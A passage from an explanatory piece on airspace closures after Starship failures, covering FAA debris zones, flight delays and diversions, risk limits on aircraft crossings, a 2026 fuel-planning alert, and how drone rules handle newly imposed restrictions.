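The earlier warning may have helped, but the March closure also lasted about 30 minutes instead of 86, so aircraft outside the zone had much less time to run low on fuel. A warning of an hour and 40 minutes would have come too late for some of the flights that most needed a reserve, because it helps only if it arrives before the agent decides how much reserve to carry. A flight from Madrid to San Juan takes more than eight hours, so its crew would have heard the warning long after taking on fuel.

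A zone also has to cover the area where debris falls. Three months after the January explosion, the US ocean agency NOAA used SpaceX's data from that flight to map where debris from future Starship failures might fall. The mapped area was more than three times the size of the airspace the FAA had closed. Both agencies say the two are not directly comparable, because NOAA's map covers many possible launches and the FAA's zones cover one. But the FAA has said that debris from past failures fell "within or near" its prepared zones, so leaving a zone does not guarantee safety.

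Diez suggested tracking rockets and debris in real time, so that controllers could treat the danger like a weather event, closing a smaller area and reopening it sooner. Controllers now rely on models. The Space Force told the FAA after about 30 minutes that all the March debris was down, but later acknowledged that it had not tracked the pieces in real time.

### The 6-minute-30-second target

The pilots' union also says that the FAA activates prepared zones too slowly. According to the union's figures from an October 2025 letter, reported by Astronomy, only one of four Starship flights that needed a debris response area had it activated within the required 6 minutes and 30 seconds, partly because SpaceX was slow to respond.

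This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which activation came four minutes after the loss of data in January and under two minutes after the explosion in March, both within the target. The figures are consistent only if the union measured something else, such as the time until crews received the warning. The difference matters because a crew can't replan around a zone until it hears about it, and an airliner at 850 km/h covers about 90 km in six and a half minutes.

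### Delays and diversions

The table lists the FAA's counts for four Starship failures. The first two rows come from AviationPros' *SpaceX Starship Explosions Impacted Nearly 500 Flights, Cost Carriers Millions* (2025), and the last two from statements on the FAA website.

| Failure | Departure delays | Aircraft held in the air | Diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | 243 | 12, for 41 minutes on average | No separate count |
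| 6 March 2025 | 171, of 28 minutes on average | 40, for 22 minutes on average | 28 |
| 27 May 2025 | 0 | 1, for 24 minutes | 1 |
| 22 May 2026 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In January, 75 of the departure delays lasted an hour or more. Aircraft also diverted that evening, although the table does not include a figure for diversions. The FAA said the next day that several aircraft had asked to divert because they were low on fuel, and Delta said four of its flights had diverted to refuel. For March, Astronomy's 2026 article gives 18 diversions, but three reports from the time give 28.

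The last two rows look much better, but those failures were different because in both cases the debris response area was for the rocket's booster, which failed over the Gulf of Mexico, and the debris fell inside the hazard area. By May 2025, the FAA was also closing much more airspace in advance, with a hazard area of 1,600 nautical miles, up from about 885 for the March launch. It also required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours.

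Closing more airspace in advance causes delays that the table leaves out. The FAA estimated that its precautions for the May 2025 launch could delay more than 175 flights by an average of 40 minutes. That is about 117 hours of delay, whether or not the rocket fails. The departure delays and holds in March add up to about 94 hours. Two of the five Starship launches in 2025 dropped debris over busy air routes. At that rate, delays as large as those in March would average 38 hours per launch.

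The comparison is rough, since the March figure excludes the 28 diversions and any delays from the smaller closure before that launch. Still, it suggests that a large advance closure is hard to justify by delay alone. Safety is the better argument, because aircraft already elsewhere do not have to leave in a hurry or wait with little fuel. In the corridor example, the drone that kept a reserve took the long route for a similar reason.

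These cases are also one-sided, because journalists and regulators document failures in much more detail than uneventful flights. Starship's launches in August and October 2025 went without incident. To judge whether aircraft should prepare for a closure, we would also need to know the burden of preparing for launches like those.

### Limits on risk and errors in forecasts

When the FAA decides what airspace to close for a launch, its safety analysis includes the chance that the rocket will fail and where the debris would go. The aircraft crews had no such forecast, and neither did any comparable group of flights, so the Starship cases cannot show whether a forecast would have improved decisions in the air.

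Forecasts of where debris will fall can be badly wrong. In November 2022, part of a Chinese Long March 5B rocket was predicted to come down over southern Europe, and the resulting warnings delayed 645 flights by an average of 29 minutes. It re-entered over the Pacific instead. The delays came to about 312 hours, more than three times the total for departure delays and holds in March 2025.

The FAA has also limited total risk. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that no aircraft may cross the most dangerous parts of a hazard area, but some may cross the outer parts. Until June 2026, the FAA allowed at most 6,412 such crossings in any 12 months. It chose this limit to be 95% confident that launches and re-entries would cause no fatal aircraft accident in 80 years. If every crossing carried the same risk, this target would allow about a one-in-ten-million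 chance of a fatal accident per crossing.

This policy combined two kinds of constraint that earlier sections treated separately: a strict ban in the centre and a cap on total crossings outside it. Pilots could not tell from their own flight plans whether the total would stay under the cap, because it depended on everyone else's flights. In June 2026, when crossings had reached only about 30% of the cap, the FAA removed it and kept the ban. As launches become more frequent, the number of aircraft exposed to the smaller risk outside the centre can now grow without a fixed limit.

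### Fuel for waiting

On 8 January 2026, the FAA issued a safety alert, *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities* (2026), after a closure a year earlier. It advised airlines and pilots to prepare for similar closures by checking launch schedules before a flight, carrying enough fuel for holding, and identifying other airports where they could land if a debris response area is activated. The FAA also warned that debris may fall outside the area, and that it does not activate these areas in oceanic airspace without radar. According to ProPublica, of about 245 such alerts in two decades, this was the first to deal with danger to aircraft from launches and re-entries.

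The alert in effect advises acting like a reserve-keeping agent, but it does not specify how many minutes of holding to plan for. Half an hour of fuel would have covered the whole March closure, while an aircraft that arrived at the start of the January closure would have needed 86 minutes. Extra fuel adds weight, which increases fuel use on every flight, including the many on which no zone opens.

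The advice is voluntary, and its effect is uncertain. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union, told the aviation magazine FLYING that most of the recommended measures were already standard practice. If he is right, the fuel emergencies in January happened despite similar precautions, and better communication before a launch might help more than another reminder about fuel.

### When a zone appears around a drone

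Drone pilots face smaller closures, for example around wildfires and rescue operations. In the United States, the FAA publishes them as NOTAMs, the official notices to pilots, which drone operators can read online or through apps. But the main NOTAM system went down on 1 February 2025, and the FAA had to rely on a backup. A drone programmed to continue unless it receives a message will keep flying even if a lost connection has blocked notice of a closure. A designer could instead have it land when its information is older than a set limit.

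Part 107, the main US regulation for small drones, requires the remote pilot to check for airspace restrictions before a flight and to comply with temporary ones. It has no separate procedure or grace period for a drone already in the air when a restriction begins, so the pilot has to leave the zone or land as soon as possible, unless an emergency justifies a deviation.

EU rules also require drone pilots to look up restricted zones before a flight. A 2021 regulation requires an authorization for each flight in U-space, which is airspace that a member state has set aside for managed drone traffic. The service provider must keep checking the authorization against new restrictions and change or withdraw it if necessary. Operators also have to prepare contingency measures, which could include a fallback plan. Operators are therefore told about changes, but they can act on them only if they get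 enough notice and the drone has enough charge.

Drone software often lets the pilot decide whether to enter restricted airspace. EU product rules for several common classes of drone require a warning when the drone may be about to breach a zone in its database, but do not require the drone to stop. In January 2025, DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, replaced its automatic blocks on flights into restricted US airspace with warnings. Neither warnings nor automatic blocks work for a new zone until its data reach the drone or its controller.

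That same month, a small drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. A temporary flight restriction was already in force, and the drone's pilot could have learned of it before take-off, so faster replanning would not have prevented the collision.

An autonomous drone in the Iberia flight's position would circle outside the closed zone until its battery ran out if its software strictly removed every action that entered the zone. The Iberia pilot could explain the problem to a controller, declare an emergency and cross. A drone needs instructions, written before the flight, on when it may cross and whom it must tell.
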